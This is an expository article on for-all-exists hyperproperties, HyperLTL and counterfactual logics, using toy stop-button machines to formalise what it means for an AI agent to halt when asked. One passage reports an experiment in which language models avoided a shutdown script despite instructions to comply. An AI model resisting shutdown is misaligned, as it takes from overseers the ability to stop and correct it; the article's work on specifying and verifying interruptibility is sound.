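# For-all-exists requirements and strategic hyperlogics for specifying what an agent would have done

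## Runs, comparisons between runs, and a small shutdown example

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Classical requirements concern one execution at a time, such as that the program never divides by zero or that every request gets an answer. Other requirements compare executions. For example, a program keeps a password secret if an outsider would have observed the same thing had the password been different. Requirements of this kind often say that for every execution there exists another that matches it in certain respects, so they are called for-all-exists requirements. Since 2014, researchers have had HyperLTL, a general logic for writing such requirements, and algorithms for checking them. In some later logics, such as HyperATL*, the matching execution must be one that a player in a game can bring about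 move by move.

Stop buttons for AI systems lead to requirements of this kind. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) quotes the EU AI Act's requirement that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the conditions that the philosopher Elliott Thornley places on an agent: it shuts down when someone presses the button, it doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. An older list by Nate Soares and colleagues also includes a tendency to repair the button if it breaks. On a day when nobody presses the button, an agent that would have obeyed and an agent that would have carried on can leave identical logs. They differ in a possible execution that did not happen, one in which someone presses the button.

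### Systems and their runs

The standard model of a finite system is a Kripke structure. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) defines it as a finite set of states, an initial state, a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state, a set of atomic propositions (simple facts, each true or false in a given state), and a labelling that lists the facts true in each state. Every state must have at least one successor, so that an execution can always continue.

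A run is an infinite sequence of sets, each containing the facts that are true at one step as the system follows its transitions from the initial state. Most of the literature calls it a trace. The definition also covers programs that terminate if we treat a finished execution as one that repeats its last state forever, as Clarkson and Schneider (2009) do in *Hyperproperties*.

A system is nondeterministic at any state with several successors. The branching may represent an outside input, an equipment fault, a choice by the agent, or a detail the modeller left out. A plain Kripke structure does not distinguish between these cases.

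### Three machines with a stop button

A toy example shows most of the difficulties. At step 0, an operator either presses a stop button or does not, and a channel either delivers signals or drops them. At step 1, the agent either halts or works, and it continues that way forever. Three facts, *press*, *deliver* and *halt*, describe the example. *Press* and *deliver* can be true only at step 0, while *halt* is false at step 0 and keeps whatever value it takes at step 1. *Deliver* describes the condition of the channel, so it is true or false even when no signal is sent.

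Machine K has a lossy channel, and its agent halts only if a button press gets through. Machine N has a perfect channel, but when the operator presses the button, its agent may either halt or keep working. Machine H also has a lossy channel, but its agent works only if it receives a "continue" token, which pressing the button withholds. Here are all the runs of the three machines.

| Run | Operator at step 0 | Channel at step 0 | Agent from step 1 on |
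|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | presses | delivers | halts |
| K2 | presses | drops | works |
| K3 | does not press | delivers | works |
| K4 | does not press | drops | works |
| N1 | presses | delivers | halts |
| N2 | presses | delivers | works |
| N3 | does not press | delivers | works |
| H1 | presses | delivers | halts |
| H2 | presses | drops | halts |
| H3 | does not press | delivers | works |
| H4 | does not press | drops | halts |

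Written out in full, K1 is the sequence {press, deliver}, {halt}, {halt}, and so on, and K4 is the empty set repeated forever. As a transition system, K has six states: four starting states, one for each combination of button and channel, plus a halted state and a working state that each lead back to themselves. (Finkbeiner's definition allows a single initial state. A blank state in front of the four would restore it, at the price of shifting every step by one.)

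Machine H follows a long-standing engineering practice. Perez describes a common fail-safe arrangement in process plants that drives the process towards its safe state whenever power or signal fails. Similarly, a train's air brakes engage when the pressure drops. The drawback is run H4, in which the agent halts although nobody asked it to.

Machine N has a rough counterpart in experiments on language models. Thorstad recounts a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a list of maths problems, that their next step would trigger a shutdown script. When also instructed to comply, Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 72% of the time and o3 2% of the time. (In a follow-up on three models by a team at DeepMind, clearer instructions removed the behaviour entirely.) A list of runs does not record such percentages, so both models would appear in it as machine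 N, because each outcome is possible for both.

### Requirements on one run at a time

Linear-time temporal logic, or LTL, is the usual language for requirements on a single run. It joins atomic facts with "not", "and" and the other Boolean connectives, and adds operators that refer to later steps. At step *i* of a run:

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at step *i* + 1.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds at step *i* or at some later step.
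- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds at step *i* and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some step *k*, with *k* at least *i*, and φ holds at every step from *i* up to but not including *k*.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Only X and U are basic, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates "not F not φ". Many papers write X, F and G as a circle, a diamond and a box.

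Run K1 satisfies X halt, and run K2 satisfies G ¬halt. Run K3 does not satisfy ¬halt U press, even though the agent in K3 never halts, because "until" requires its right-hand side to be true at some point, and in K3 the press never comes. The weak until, written W, drops that requirement. Operators can also be nested. G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often, and G (press → F halt) means that a halt eventually follows every press.

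A system satisfies an LTL formula when every one of its runs does. So H satisfies G (press → F halt), but K fails it because of run K2, and N fails it because of run N2. An LTL formula picks out the set of runs that satisfy it, and Clarkson and Schneider call any such set a trace property. A system with the set of runs *T* satisfies the trace property *P* exactly when *T* ⊆ *P*. Clarkson and Schneider's examples include a ban on writing to the network after reading from a file, which an inspector can check one run at a time, without remembering earlier runs.

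### Why secrecy takes more than one run

"The secret does not affect the output" is not a trace property. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's runs are in that set, so a system that satisfies it still does after some of its runs are deleted. Deleting runs can, however, break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that holds a secret bit and nondeterministically outputs 0, 1, or the secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret. If we delete every run in which the output differs from the secret, the remaining system leaks the secret completely, yet each of its runs, such as "secret 1, output 1", was already a run of the original. The leaking system therefore satisfies every trace property that the original satisfies. It leaks because it lacks other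 runs, such as "secret 1, output 0".

(The original system is innocent only as far as possibilities go. If it picks among its three options with equal chances, the output equals the secret two times in three.)

We need a requirement on the whole set of runs, which Clarkson and Schneider named a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty **H** is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it when the system's set of runs *T* is a member of **H**. The stop-button example has eight conceivable runs (press or not, deliver or drop, halt or work). These form 2⁸ = 256 sets of runs, each of which is a trace property, so there are 2²⁵⁶ hyperproperties. Every trace property *P* corresponds to the hyperproperty that consists of all subsets of *P*.

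Hyperproperties also arise outside secrecy. "The mean response time over all executions is under a second" is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because a slow execution may be acceptable if enough fast ones offset it. Requiring the mean response time to be under a second within each execution would be a trace property.

### HyperLTL

A set of sets is no practical way to write a requirement down. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL for that purpose. It is LTL with names for runs. A formula begins with quantifiers over run variables π, π′ and so on, and continues with a quantifier-free body in which each fact carries the name of the run it belongs to:

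φ ::= ∃π. φ | ∀π. φ | ψ

ψ ::= a_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

The other connectives and the operators F, G and W are abbreviations, as in LTL. To evaluate a formula on a set of runs *T*, we record which run each variable currently stands for.

- ∀π. φ holds if φ holds for every choice of a run in *T* to stand for π.
- ∃π. φ holds if φ holds for at least one such choice.
- a_π holds at step *i* if the fact *a* is true at step *i* of the run that π stands for.
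- The Boolean and temporal operators work as before, except that a temporal operator moves all the chosen runs forward together.

The last clause makes the comparison synchronous, so step 5 of one run is always compared with step 5 of the other. Existential quantifiers range only over *T*, so a run that the system does not have cannot satisfy them.

Older logics such as CTL* also quantify over executions, but they cannot make these comparisons. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) explains that once a CTL* formula chooses a second path, the rest of the formula can no longer refer to the first. A HyperLTL formula can refer to all the chosen runs at once.

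One way of putting secrecy into HyperLTL is observational determinism, which Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, write with *l* for the public input and *o* for the public output:

∀π. ∀π′. G (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Any two runs with the same public input must have the same output, so the secret cannot affect the output. For the stop-button machines, we can treat *press* and *deliver* as the inputs and *halt* as the output. Machines K and H satisfy the formula because no two runs of either machine share both inputs. Machine N does not, because N1 and N2 have the same inputs but differ in *halt* at step 1.

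Observational determinism is strict. It also rejects the system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, because that system's output varies for reasons that may have nothing to do with the secret. A requirement that tolerates such variation, like generalized noninterference, has to ask whether a suitable further run exists, and so it needs an existential quantifier after the universal ones. A small formula of this for-all-exists shape is

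∀π. ∃π′. (press_π ↔ ¬press_π′) ∧ (deliver_π ↔ deliver_π′)

In words, the formula is "For every run π there exists a run π′ such that the operator presses the button in exactly one of the two, and the channel is in the same condition in both." The part after the quantifiers is called the matching condition, and a run that can serve as π′ is called a witness run. All three machines satisfy this formula. In K, for example, K1 and K3 are witnesses for each other, and so are K2 and K4. The order of the quantifiers matters because the witness may depend on π. If ∃π′ came first, a single run would have to differ from every run, including itself, in whether the operator presses the button, so no machine would satisfy the formula.

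*OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) gives a more realistic case. A multithreaded program compares an internal number, the mask, with a secret PIN, and later publishes a result. The requirement is that for every run in which each thread gets a turn infinitely often, there is a run with a different PIN that ends with the same result. In a three-bit version where the mask may start anywhere, the requirement fails. The mask counts down, and when it equals the PIN, the comparison leaks into the result. A run with PIN 001 can end with the result 010, which no other PIN can produce, so this run has no witness. If the mask always starts below the PIN, the two are never equal, so the result depends only on the mask and every run has a witness.

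### Three questions about a formula

Model checking is the problem of deciding whether a given finite system satisfies a given formula. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some set of runs satisfies the formula. Synthesis is the problem of building a system that satisfies the formula, or determining that this is impossible.

The answers can differ for the same formula. For example, ∀π. G ¬press_π means "in no run does the operator ever press the button". Model checking it on K, N or H gives the answer no. It is satisfiable, because the set containing only run K4 satisfies it. But no agent can guarantee it, because the press is an input and the agent does not choose its inputs.

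Checking satisfiability is useful mainly for testing the requirement itself, since a formula that no set of runs satisfies contains a contradiction. HyperLTL formulas with only one kind of quantifier are about as hard to test as LTL formulas. But Finkbeiner reports that the problem is undecidable for the for-all-exists class, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer on every formula in the class.

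Synthesis searches for a strategy, a rule that computes each output from the inputs received so far. *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) represents a strategy as an infinite tree that branches on every possible input and has the system's output at each node. Each branch is a run, and the formula must hold of the whole set of runs. Because the tree has a branch for every sequence of inputs, a strategy cannot meet a requirement by omitting an inconvenient input. It also cannot respond to the same inputs in two ways. The rules by which the agents of K and H react to the button and the channel are strategies in this sense. Machine N does not follow a strategy, because it sometimes halts and sometimes keeps working after the same press.

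## Generalized noninterference and the limits of finite observation

The best-known for-all-exists requirement comes from computer security. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference for computers whose users hold different security clearances. If deleting every command from the high-clearance users leaves the low-clearance users' observations unchanged, no information has flowed from high to low. Goguen and Meseguer modelled the computer as a deterministic state machine, in which the current state and the next command determine the next state. There is therefore only one possible answer to what the low-clearance users would have observed without those commands, and we can find it by running the machine again without them.

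Many systems are nondeterministic. Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons for allowing nondeterminism that outsiders can see. A scheduler may run processes in varying orders, which is harmless as long as secrets cannot influence the scheduler. And a modeller who does not know the exact probability of an event may record only that it may or may not happen. In both cases, a definition that requires identical outputs is too strict, for the same reason that observational determinism is.

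*Automated Software Verification of Hyperliveness* (Beutner, 2024) gives a small example program with a secret input h, a public input l and a public output o. The program picks any natural number x. If h is greater than l, it outputs l plus x. Otherwise it outputs the larger of x and l. When l is a natural number, either branch can output any number from l upwards, so an outsider who sees l and o cannot rule out any value of h. But two runs with the same l can have different outputs, so the program fails observational determinism.

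Daryl McCullough extended noninterference to nondeterministic systems in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), producing generalized noninterference (GNI). As both titles suggest, McCullough also cared about what happens when secure components are connected. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), McCullough recommended a further property, restrictiveness, partly because connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system.

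### The formula

In HyperLTL, with h for the secret input and o for what the outsider sees, GNI is

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G (h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ G (o_π′ ↔ o_π″)

The first conjunct requires the witness run π″ to have the same secret input as π at every step, and the second requires π″ to look the same as π′ to the outsider at every step. If the formula holds, every observation the outsider can make is therefore compatible with every sequence of secret inputs the system can receive. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) conclude in *HyperATL* that nondeterminism is then the only explanation for the output.

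If the system also has public inputs, they belong in the second conjunct, because the outsider knows them. Clarkson and colleagues include them by requiring π″to agree with π′ on all public variables. They also give a simpler related property, noninference, which is closer to Goguen and Meseguer's idea of deleting commands. It requires that for every run there is another in which the public variables have the same values and a fixed dummy value replaces every secret input.

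McCullough's original definition required the right secret inputs and the right public events, each in the right order, but it did not fix how the two sequences interleave. The HyperLTL formula compares runs step by step, so it also covers timing. Timing matters for a program such as Clarkson and colleagues' loop that counts a secret h down to zero. The loop outputs nothing, but an outsider who can see when it ends learns h.

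### The one-time pad

A one-time pad hides a message by combining it with a random key of the same length. In the smallest version, the message is a single bit. At step 0, a machine draws a random bit b and keeps it hidden. At step 1, it reads a secret bit h and outputs o = h ⊕ b, where ⊕ is exclusive or (xor), which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Nothing happens after that, so the machine has four runs.

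| Run | Hidden bit b | Secret h | Output o |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pad fails observational determinism, since P1 and P3 have the same input but different outputs. However, it satisfies GNI. Let x be the secret of any run π, and let y be the output of any run π′. The witness run must have secret x and output y. The run with secret x and b = x ⊕ y has both, because x ⊕ (x ⊕ y) = y. For example, if π is P1 and π′ is P2, the witness must have secret 0 and output 1, so it is P3. P3 has b = 1 while P1 and P2 have b = 0, which is allowed because the formula does not mention b.

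It does matter that b stays hidden. If the machine published b, the outsider would see it, so the second conjunct would have to cover b as well as o. Then P1 and P2 would have no witness, because no run has b = 0, h = 0 and o = 1. (Whether the person who enters the secret can see b is a separate question, which arises once the parties have strategies.)

GNI also requires the machine to use the key only once. Suppose the machine reads two secret bits and xors both with the same b. A run with the secrets 0, 1 can output 0, 1, but no run with the secrets 0, 0 can, because equal secrets give equal outputs. GNI therefore fails, and an outsider who sees 0, 1 learns that the two secret bits differ. If the machine draws a fresh bit at each step, GNI holds again. The witness's hidden bit at each step is the xor of π's secret and π′'s output at that step.

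Like the earlier requirement on possible outputs, GNI doesn't constrain probabilities, so it would still hold if b were 0 in 999 runs out of 1,000. Clarkson and Schneider describe a separate, stronger hyperproperty, probabilistic noninterference, which requires each public observation to have the same probability whatever the secret is.

### Hypersafety and hyperliveness

Requirements on single runs come in two basic kinds. A safety property, such as "the agent never halts", rules out something bad. Every violation shows at some finite point in the run, and nothing that happens afterward can repair it. A liveness property, such as "the agent eventually halts", requires something good that always remains possible. The agent may still halt no matter how long it has run without halting.

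Clarkson and Schneider carried this distinction over to sets of runs. They imagine an observer who watches a system's states from outside as they occur and can reset the system at any time to start a new run. At any moment, the observer has collected a finite set of finite run beginnings, called an observation. A set of runs *T* extends an observation *M*, written *M* ≤ *T*, if every beginning in *M* is the beginning of some run in *T*. *T* may also contain runs the observer has not seen at all. The definitions are as follows.

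- A hyperproperty **H** is hypersafety if for every *T* not in **H** there is an observation *M* ≤ *T* such that no set *T*′ with *M* ≤ *T*′ is in **H**.
- A hyperproperty **H** is hyperliveness if for every observation *M* there is a set *T* in **H** with *M* ≤ *T*.

Clarkson and Schneider's version of observational determinism is a hypersafety property. It requires that any two runs that look alike to the outsider at step 0 also look alike at every later step. If the outsider can see all three stop-button facts, machine N violates this version too, and the first two steps of N1 and N2 are enough to prove it, whatever other runs N may have.

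GNI is hyperliveness. To prove this, take any observation *M* and extend each of its beginnings to an infinite run, for example by repeating its last state forever. This gives finitely many runs t₁, …, tₙ. For each pair i and j, let tᵢⱼ be the run that takes its secret inputs from tᵢ and everything else from tⱼ, and let *T* be the set of all these runs. Since tᵢᵢ is tᵢ, *T* contains the original runs and so extends *M*. For any two runs tᵢⱼ and tₖₗ in *T*, the witness must have the secret inputs of tᵢ and the public facts of tₗ, and tᵢₗ has both. So *T*, which has at most n² runs, satisfies GNI.

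Coenen and colleagues describe the same idea more briefly, as adding the missing run for each pair of runs without a witness. They point out that GNI is hyperliveness even though its matching condition, read as a requirement on a single combined run, is a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that any requirement that a system with certain runs must also have certain others is hyperliveness. Many secrecy requirements have this form.

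Some requirements belong to neither class, but Clarkson and Schneider proved that every hyperproperty **P** is the intersection of a hypersafety hyperproperty and a hyperliveness one. The proof constructs both. Let Safe(**P**) contain every set of runs *T* such that each observation *M* ≤ *T* can be extended to a member of **P**. If *T* is not in Safe(**P**), then some observation of *T* cannot be extended to a member of **P**. No set that extends this observation is in Safe(**P**), so Safe(**P**) is hypersafety.

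Let Live(**P**) contain the members of **P** and every set of runs outside Safe(**P**). It is hyperliveness because every observation extends to a member of **P** or, if it does not, all its extensions lie outside Safe(**P**). Since every member of **P** is in Safe(**P**), the sets of runs in both Safe(**P**) and Live(**P**) are exactly the members of **P**.

For GNI, every observation can be repaired, so Safe(GNI) contains all sets of runs and rules out nothing.

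### Why the quantifiers do not settle the class

It is tempting to read the class off the quantifiers, with for-all formulas as hypersafety and for-all-exists formulas as hyperliveness. The stop-button facts give counterexamples. Consider

∀π. ∃π′. (press_π → X halt_π) ∧ G (halt_π ↔ halt_π′)

The second conjunct requires some run to halt at the same steps as π, and π itself does. The formula therefore means only that the agent halts one step after any press at step 0. This requirement is a hypersafety property, and the first two steps of K2 prove that machine K violates it.

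By contrast, the earlier formula ∀π. ∃π′. (press_π ↔ ¬press_π′) ∧ (deliver_π ↔ deliver_π′) is hyperliveness. Given any observation, we can extend its beginnings to infinite runs and add a copy of each run with *press* reversed at step 0. If we add the conjunct press_π → X halt_π, the formula is neither hyperliveness nor hypersafety. It is not hyperliveness because K2 violates it in a way that no extension can repair. A set containing only K3 also violates it, but we can repair any observation of K3 by adding a run in which the operator presses and the agent halts, so the formula is not hypersafety.

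The first formula illustrates a general fact. Beutner, Carral and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* that every for-all-exists formula that is hypersafety is equivalent to a formula with only universal quantifiers. Their argument uses the fact that a hypersafety requirement still holds after we delete runs. Suppose a set of runs satisfies such a formula, and choose values t₁, …, tₙ for the universal variables. If we delete all the other runs, the formula still holds, so its witness runs must be among t₁, …, tₙ. We can therefore replace each existential variable with one of the universal ones, and join the finitely many ways of doing so with "or". A requirement that needs a witness run beyond the universally chosen ones is therefore never hypersafety.

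A for-all formula can be hyperliveness under Clarkson and Schneider's definitions. One example is the first HyperLTL version of observational determinism, ∀π. ∀π′. G (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′), which compares the public inputs over the whole length of both runs. Two runs whose inputs have agreed so far and whose outputs differ do not yet violate it, because their inputs may still diverge. We can therefore extend any observation so that no two runs share all their inputs, and the extended set satisfies the formula. If we instead require the outputs to agree until the inputs first differ, with the body (o_π ↔ o_π′) W ¬(l_π ↔ l_π′), we get a hypersafety formula.

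No algorithm can decide, for every HyperLTL formula, whether it expresses a hypersafety property. Beutner and colleagues showed that this problem is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve either.

### What testing can and cannot establish

A tester who can only run a system and reset it can never refute a hyperliveness requirement, because whatever the tester observes could also have come from a system that satisfies the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider explain that an observer of a black box can see which choices the system permits but not which it denies. A system violates GNI when it lacks a run that GNI requires, and no finite number of tests can show that a run is missing.

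Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, studied monitors, programs that watch a system's executions and try to reach a verdict. They call a formula monitorable if every observation can grow into one that settles the question for good, whether as satisfied or as violated. For formulas of the form ∀π. ∃π′. G F, where F compares the facts of the two runs at the current step, they found an exact test. The formula is non-monitorable if and only if both of these conditions hold:

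- Some combination of facts does not match itself under F, so a run cannot always be its own witness.
- Every combination of facts matches some combination under F, so no single run is enough to show a violation.

An example is F = (a_π ↔ ¬a_π′). Whatever the monitor has observed, one possible continuation is the set of all conceivable runs, which satisfies the formula. Another is a set in which *a* is true in every run at the same later step, and this set violates the formula, so the monitor can never reach a verdict.

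GNI is non-monitorable for a similar reason. By the proof above, any observation extends to a set of runs that satisfies GNI. It also extends to a set that violates GNI, in which, at some later step, the output equals the secret in every run and both values occur. So black-box testing cannot confirm GNI either.

If a tester resets the one-time pad twenty times, with a mix of secrets, and finds o = h every time, this logically refutes nothing, because P3 may come next. A fair pad would produce such a streak only about once in a million attempts, so the tester has good reason to suspect that b is stuck at 0. But this inference is statistical and depends on an assumption about how the machine draws b.

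Knowing the system's structure can make refutation possible. Suppose the tester knows that b is the same after every reset, but not its value. Two tests are then enough. If the secret 0 gives the output 0 and the secret 1 gives the output 1, the machine has no run with the secret 0 and the output 1, so GNI fails. Similarly, Clarkson and Schneider note that Goguen and Meseguer's original noninterference becomes hypersafety if only deterministic machines count as possible systems. Such a machine has only one candidate for the run without high commands, and the tester can produce it.

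Stucki and colleagues built a monitor on this principle and applied it to a version of data minimization, the rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that programs should collect only the data they need. Their requirement has one switch between universal and existential quantifiers and covers data from several independent sources. The monitor collects executions that might form a counterexample, then uses static analysis of the program to check whether the missing match could exist. Its verdicts are sound, but it returns none when the analysis is too imprecise. *Monitoring hyperproperties with circuits (2022)*, which builds monitors without such an analysis, leaves formulas with alternating quantifiers to future work and expects that rewriting can remove the alternation in very few cases.

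### Removing behaviours

Programmers often refine a loose specification, removing permitted behaviours step by step until a computer can execute the result. Refinement only deletes runs, so it preserves requirements on single runs, but it can break GNI. Suppose an implementer replaces the pad's random bit b with the constant 0. Only P1 and P2 remain, and in both the output equals the secret. Both were runs of the original machine, but GNI requires the witness P3 for this pair, and P3 has been deleted. Fixing b to 1 also breaks GNI, because the output is then always the opposite of the secret.

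The stop-button formula is fragile in the same way. If we delete the two runs of machine K in which the operator presses the button, K3 and K4 remain, and neither has a witness.

Refinement preserves for-all requirements, because if every pair of runs in *T* satisfies a condition, so does every pair in a subset of *T*. The same is true of any formula with only universal quantifiers, whether or not it is hypersafety. Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement also preserves every hypersafety requirement, however it is written. If a subset of *T* violated such a requirement, some observation of that subset would establish a violation that no further observation could undo. It would also be an observation of *T*, so *T* would violate the requirement too.

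An engineer who wants a requirement that survives refinement can therefore choose observational determinism over GNI, but must give up systems like the one-time pad. Adding runs can also break GNI. A machine that reads a secret bit and always outputs 0 satisfies GNI. If we add a run with the secret 1 and the output 1, GNI fails until we also add a run with the secret 0 and the output 1. A proof of GNI therefore applies only to one exact set of runs, and GNI may fail once an implementer fixes a choice that the model left open or a controller deletes some of the system's transitions.

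## Writing "would have stopped if asked" with quantifiers over runs

The phrase "would have stopped if asked" has several possible translations into HyperLTL. Three of them give different verdicts on the stop-button machines K, N and H:

- Possible stop: ∃π. press_π ∧ X halt_π
- Matched stop: ∀π. ∃π′. (deliver_π ↔ deliver_π′) ∧ press_π′ ∧ X halt_π′
- Guaranteed stop: ∀π. press_π → X halt_π

Possible stop requires that some run has a press and a halt. Matched stop requires that, for every run, some run with the same channel condition has a press and a halt. Guaranteed stop requires the agent to halt in every run with a press.

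| Formula | K | N | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible stop | true | true | true |
| Matched stop | false | true | true |
| Guaranteed stop | false | false | true |

Runs K1, N1 and H1 each contain a press and a halt, so all three machines satisfy possible stop. The requirement is very weak, because one such run is enough even if the agent ignores the button in all the others.

Machine K fails matched stop because of its faulty channel. In K4 the channel drops signals, so a witness for K4 must be a run with a dropping channel and a press. The only such run is K2, but the agent works in K2, so K4 has no witness. In machine N the channel always delivers, so N1 is a witness for every run. In machine H, H1 is a witness for the two runs with a working channel, and H2 for the two with a dropping channel.

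K2 and N2 violate guaranteed stop, and H satisfies it, as with the earlier LTL formula G (press → F halt).

Of these formulas, only matched stop compares runs. Guaranteed stop is the LTL formula press → X halt with a universal quantifier in front, so it is an ordinary trace property.

### Could and would

Matched stop describes what the agent could have done, because its existential quantifier needs only one suitable run. In machine N, that run is N1. But in N2 the operator presses the button under the same conditions and the agent keeps working. So on a day when nobody presses N's button, it is false that the agent would have stopped if asked, even though it could have. "Would" needs a universal quantifier over the alternative runs.

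Matched stop and guaranteed stop agree when the inputs determine the outcome. K and H each have exactly one run with a press and a given channel condition, so for both systems "some such run halts" and "every such run halts" are equivalent.

Official definitions often use "can". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanisms. Machine N may halt when its operator presses the button, but the operator cannot count on it, so this is presumably not the ability the definition refers to. HyperATL* captures a stronger sense of "can", in which someone has a strategy that brings about the run.

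### The closest run with a press

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis of "would" in 1973. "If φ had been true, ψ would have been true" holds in a world if ψ is true in all the closest worlds where φ is true. For "might", ψ need only be true in one of them. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) applies this analysis with infinite runs in place of worlds.

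They compare runs by their differences from the actual run. Suppose we track the facts *press* and *deliver*. Then a run π₂ is at least as close to π as π₁ is, written π₂ ≤_π π₁, if π₂ agrees with π on these facts wherever π₁ does. In HyperLTL this is

G ((press_π ↔ press_π₁) → (press_π ↔ press_π₂)) ∧ G ((deliver_π ↔ deliver_π₁) → (deliver_π ↔ deliver_π₂))

We can now evaluate "if the operator had pressed, the agent would have halted" on individual runs.

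- On K3 it is true. K1 differs from K3 only in the press, while K2 also differs in the channel, so K1 is the closest run with a press, and it halts.
- On K4 it is false, because the closest run with a press is K2.
- On N3 it is false, because N1 and N2 are equally close and N2 works. "Might have halted" is true.
- On H3 and H4 it is true, because the closest runs are H1 and H2.

The counterfactual therefore distinguishes a quiet day on machine K with a working channel from one without, even though the agent behaves the same on both.

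With quantifiers over runs, the requirement that the counterfactual hold on every run is

∀π. ∀π₁. ∃π₂. ∀π₃. press_π₁ → (press_π₂ ∧ π₂ ≤_π π₁ ∧ ((press_π₃ ∧ π₃ ≤_π π₂) → X halt_π₃))

Here π is the actual run and π₁ is any run with a press. For each π₁, the formula requires a run π₂ with a press, at least as close to π as π₁ is, such that the agent halts in every run that has a press and is at least as close to π as π₂ is. For example, if π is K3 and π₁ is K2, then K1 can serve as π₂.

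The formula is this complicated because a closest run need not exist. Suppose an operator sends a "continue" signal at every step, and we want to know what would have happened if the signals had eventually ended for good. A run in which they end after step 10 is closer than one in which they end after step 5, and one in which they end after step 11 is closer still. Finkbeiner and Siber show the same problem with an elevator that "would eventually only move downwards". The run π₂ acts as a threshold, so the formula works whether or not the chain of ever closer runs has an end. When closest runs do exist, as in the stop-button machines, a simpler for-all-exists formula is enough: for every run with a press and no halt, there is a strictly closer run with a press.

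Finkbeiner and Siber also had to change Lewis's definition, which assumes that we can rank any two worlds by closeness. Suppose we track *halt* as well. K1 now differs from K3 in the press and the halt, and K2 differs from K3 in the press and the channel. Neither set of differences contains the other, so neither run is closer to K3. Lewis's formula starts with ∃π₂ and requires only one threshold run, so K1 would make the counterfactual true even though K2 is also a closest run and the agent works in it. Finkbeiner and Siber put ∀π₁ in front, so that for every run with a press there must be a threshold run at least as close. They prove that the two definitions agree whenever all runs can be ranked.

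Tracking *halt* is a poor choice because it would make N2 closer to N3 than N1 is. The agent "would have kept working" merely because it did keep working. In Finkbeiner and Siber's elevator example, closeness depends only on the actions.

Closeness doesn't matter if we require the counterfactual to hold in every run. No run is closer to a given run than that run itself, so when the operator presses in a run, the counterfactual holds there only if the agent halts in that same run. Every run with a press must therefore halt, which is guaranteed stop. Conversely, if every run with a press halts, so do the closest ones. The long formula is thus equivalent to a trace property.

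The counterfactual becomes a real comparison when we restrict it to runs without a press, or to one recorded run. Suppose K's channel fails only when the operator presses, so that K4 disappears. K3 is then the only run without a press, and the counterfactual is true there because of K1. But guaranteed stop still fails because of K2. The verdict on K3 is also questionable, since the closeness relation holds the channel's condition fixed even though pressing may itself break the channel. A closeness relation contains assumptions about what depends on what, which the modeller has to supply.

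Finkbeiner and Siber proved that an algorithm can decide such counterfactuals for a recorded run that ends in an endless loop, as long as temporal formulas define both the possible runs and the closeness relation.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, study the reverse question of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. They define a minimal contrastive explanation as a run that has a different outcome and differs from the actual run in certain inputs, where no other run with a different outcome differs from the actual run in only some of those inputs. In HyperLTL, the search for such a run has the form "there exists a run such that for all runs", with the closeness relation in the body. They also define a minimal sufficient reason as a smallest set of input values that guarantees the actual outcome.

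On machine K, the minimal contrastive explanation for why the agent works in K4 is K1, which differs from K4 in both the press and the channel. K4 has two minimal sufficient reasons, the missing press and the dropping channel, since either one alone guarantees that the agent works. This fits Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's theorem that every minimal contrastive explanation changes at least one input in each minimal sufficient reason. Their framework assumes that the inputs determine the run, so it doesn't cover machine N.

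### When a branching-time logic is enough

Many shutdown questions keep the past fixed and change one act. Branching-time logics such as CTL* can express these, using E for "on some continuation from the current state" and A for "on every continuation". If the operator can press at any step, one possible requirement is

A G (¬halt → E X (press ∧ A X halt))

As long as the agent has not halted, the operator can press at the next step, and the agent then halts one step later, whatever else happens. The E expresses "could press" and the A expresses "would halt". The alternative run shares the actual run's past because it branches from the state the actual run has reached.

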